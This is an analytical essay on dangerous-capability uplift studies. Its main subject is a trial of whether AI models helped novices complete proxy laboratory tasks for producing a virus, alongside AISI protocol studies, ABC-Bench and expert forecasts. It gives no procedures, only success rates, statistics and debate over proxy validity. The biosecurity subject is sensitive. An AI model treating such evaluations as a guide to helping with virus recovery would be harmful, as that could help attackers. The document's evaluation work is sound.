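The five tasks represented work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was practice at measuring small volumes of liquid. Three "core" tasks followed: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. For safety, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

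| Task | Internet only | AI and internet | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
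| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Some of these success rates are calculated from the published differences and ratios. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive. The estimated median time to succeed was 31 days with AI and 45 without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

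### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, though. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so a group that starts a task more often will tend to lead at later steps too. The researchers' statistical model is a better guide because it counts only the furthest step each person reached on each task. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

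The researchers also set a "milestone" for each task, to give credit for partial progress. In the AI group, ten people reached the milestone for virus production but 14 completed the task, so at least four finished without passing the supposed intermediate step. The milestone and the final result measured different things, and after the trial, before they knew who had been in which group, the researchers lowered the threshold for success to a fifth of its original level. AISI's argument that a model can't do the whole task if it fails a component would have been wrong here, because the component wasn't necessary.

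### Three tasks or one job?

The result for all three core tasks counts people who passed three component tests, rather than one test of the whole task. Participants didn't have to use the DNA they had assembled to produce the virus, because the researchers supplied what they needed. Nor did they have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Each task was a chain of steps, often over many days, so the trial tested integration skill within tasks but hardly at all between them.

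The pass rates on individual tasks poorly predicted how many participants would complete all three. Multiplying the three rates gives a predicted completion rate of 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

Part of the reason is that people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. Multiplying only the rates for DNA assembly and virus production accounts for this and gives about four expected successes in the whole trial, but there were nine. People who did well on one task therefore probably tended to do well on the other. The multiplication also wrongly predicts that the AI group would do better, though the groups differed by only one person.

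When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production. If success at each task were independent of the others, 13% would complete all three. They assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%. Their estimate for cell culture was almost exactly right, but their estimates for the other two tasks were far too high.

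### What the trial can rule out

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting AI to raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Because so few people finished, the trial could detect only very large effects. It would have had a 36% chance of detecting a true increase from 6.6% to about 12%. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring harmful capability uplift. It advises researchers to decide beforehand how large an improvement would matter, giving fivefold as an example, and then test whether they can rule it out, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The trial is quite informative by that standard, because its 95% interval for the ratio between the groups, 0.24 to 2.62, excludes a fivefold improvement, though not a doubling.

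After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (range 0.74 to 2.62). If AI raised the chance of success on each of the three core tasks by that much and the tasks were independent, novices would be nearly three times as likely to complete all three. But the model's estimate for the core tasks together is only 1.3 (range 0.69 to 2.35).

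They think mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but probably gave modest help. They also conclude that a model's performance on knowledge tests may overstate its effect in a laboratory. These conclusions seem fair, as long as nobody takes "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

### Written plans and digital tasks

AI has helped people without a scientific background do much better on tasks that only required writing. AISI asked a group of them to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

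Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the improvement in percentage points depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of that group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% with AI. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean about 82%. The odds ratios in the laboratory trial were much smaller. AI users had about 1.8 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, the largest ratio of the five tasks, and 0.8 times the odds of completing the three core tasks.

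AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. AISI checked the scale by having some protocols carried out in a laboratory. These trials help show that a plan with a good score is workable, but they don't show that the novice who wrote it could carry it out.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. In another 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks.

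AISI also ran laboratory studies, and reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model, so these results don't measure uplift. The link between use and success might also arise because keen participants both used the model more and worked harder. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use had no clear link with success at cell culture.

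ABC-Bench tests models without novices on three separate digital tasks related to assembling viral DNA. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested scored higher than the median PhD biologist on all three. Some models had perfect scores on the two tasks with well-documented methods, but models did worse on the third, which had no published method.

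SecureBio is cautious about comparing the models with the biologists, whose scores varied a lot, perhaps because some were more motivated than others. All three tasks involved programming, where the models beat the biologists most consistently. The benchmark may therefore partly show that models are better programmers than biologists.

SecureBio also tested one of these skills in a real laboratory in June 2025. An OpenAI model wrote the code for a robot that assembled DNA, while a human assistant supplied the kit's instructions, sent photographs and passed on error messages. All three attempts worked. This is encouraging, but a method that works only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

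The results are easier to reconcile when we look at which parts of the job each study left out:

| Study | What people or models had to produce | What they didn't have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's protocol study | A feasible written plan | Carry it out | 4.7 times the odds with AI |
| ABC-Bench | Designs and computer code | Laboratory work, or joining the tasks together | Every model above the median biologist |
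| SecureBio's robot test | Assembled DNA | Handle liquids, or find a procedure | 3 successes in 3 attempts |
| Hong and colleagues' trial | Finished laboratory work | Obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks together | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

A novice could therefore get a good plan from a model and still fail to carry it out. The same model could do well with a robot and a prepared kit but badly when a novice asked it which materials to choose.

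### Was practical skill the obstacle?

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully put into words. A trained biologist may see at a glance that cells are unhealthy, much as Annett's operator judged by sound.

Researchers who study the history of weapons programmes have long argued that documents and equipment aren't enough to make a weapon, even for a state. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on knowledge that people pass on in person. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that the success of biological programmes also depended on how well they organised their specialists and shared knowledge. The novices in the trial worked alone without a mentor, so we might expect them to struggle. But the programmes in these histories had no AI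 models to consult.

Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

The results for the separate tasks fit less well with the idea that practical skill was the obstacle. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on practical skill, yet it had the highest success rate of the core tasks, and the AI group had its largest lead there. The AI group was slightly behind on DNA assembly, where participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right materials. If practical skill were the only obstacle, we would expect AI to help more with DNA assembly than with cell culture.

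Bad advice is a likely reason the models didn't help novices more in the lab. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

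AISI saw a related weakness in 2025, when it tested models on designing DNA constructs on a computer. The models could retrieve the pieces but struggled to complete the whole design, sometimes because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. This is a failure of the models' own integration skill, which practice at the bench would not fix.

### Getting good answers out of a model

A novice may follow a wrong answer for days, while an expert can often spot it and ask a better question. Many benchmarks don't test for this problem because experts write their questions in technical language.

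The participants also used the models very unevenly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose problems. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but this may not have been enough. As the trial went on, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

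METR (2026), a research organisation with a staff member among the trial's senior authors, points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' ability together. If people get better at using models, the same model could provide more uplift later. But heavy users in this trial weren't clearly more successful, so encouraging people to ask more questions might not help much by itself.

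The time limit may also have affected the results. The sessions added up to 156 hours, and participants couldn't start the RNA task until more than halfway through. In a longer trial, the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps might have become a lead in completed tasks, or the internet group might equally have caught up. An attacker wouldn't necessarily have the same deadline, and results at eight weeks can't show which would happen with more time.

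### Can harmless tasks stand in for dangerous ones?

The usual justification for a proxy task is that it requires the same skills as the dangerous one. The trial's tasks are fairly convincing in this respect, because they required real laboratory techniques and a physical result. They still left out much of what an attacker would have to do.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test this justification. They suggest rating each task on characteristics such as complexity, the expertise it requires and the materials involved, then using the ratings to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other. They could then choose a proxy that is similar enough to the dangerous task.

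Researchers can safely check only pairs in which both tasks are harmless, so they have to assume that the same relationship holds for dangerous tasks. That assumption may be reasonable when only the materials differ, but less so when the dangerous task also involves secrecy, scarce supplies or fear of arrest.

The framework doesn't yet have a settled standard for a good proxy either. In one place, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in the results it is meant to predict, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In another, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. The median correlation of 0.46 between soldiers' written and hands-on scores would meet only the second standard.

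They also work through an example with assumed numbers, in which a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid and one with no similarity has a 68% chance. They present the example only as an illustration and say that the characteristics, weights and formula all need testing. Until someone tests them, the case for most proxy tasks rests on expert judgment.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Most thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct a real pathogen.

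The same people were much less accurate about the trial itself. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small and their differences weren't statistically significant. Still, virologists may well underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner, since experts tend to forget steps that have become automatic.

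METR says we don't yet know whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Leaving out difficult parts of the job could make novices look too capable, while a fixed deadline and inexperience with AI could make them look less capable than a determined attacker. These differences may also affect the two groups unequally, so they could raise or lower the measured uplift.

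### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people over a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run before each release.

There is indirect evidence that newer models would help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026. A newer model recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method, whereas a model from mid-2025 had got both wrong. If bad advice was the main obstacle in DNA assembly, more novices should now be able to complete it. But better advice may make little difference to the number who finish if they would have failed at the practical work anyway.

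After learning the result from Parry and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Even the increase predicted for 2030 would be hard to detect. If 6.6% of people using only the internet still succeeded, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase to 11% with AI.
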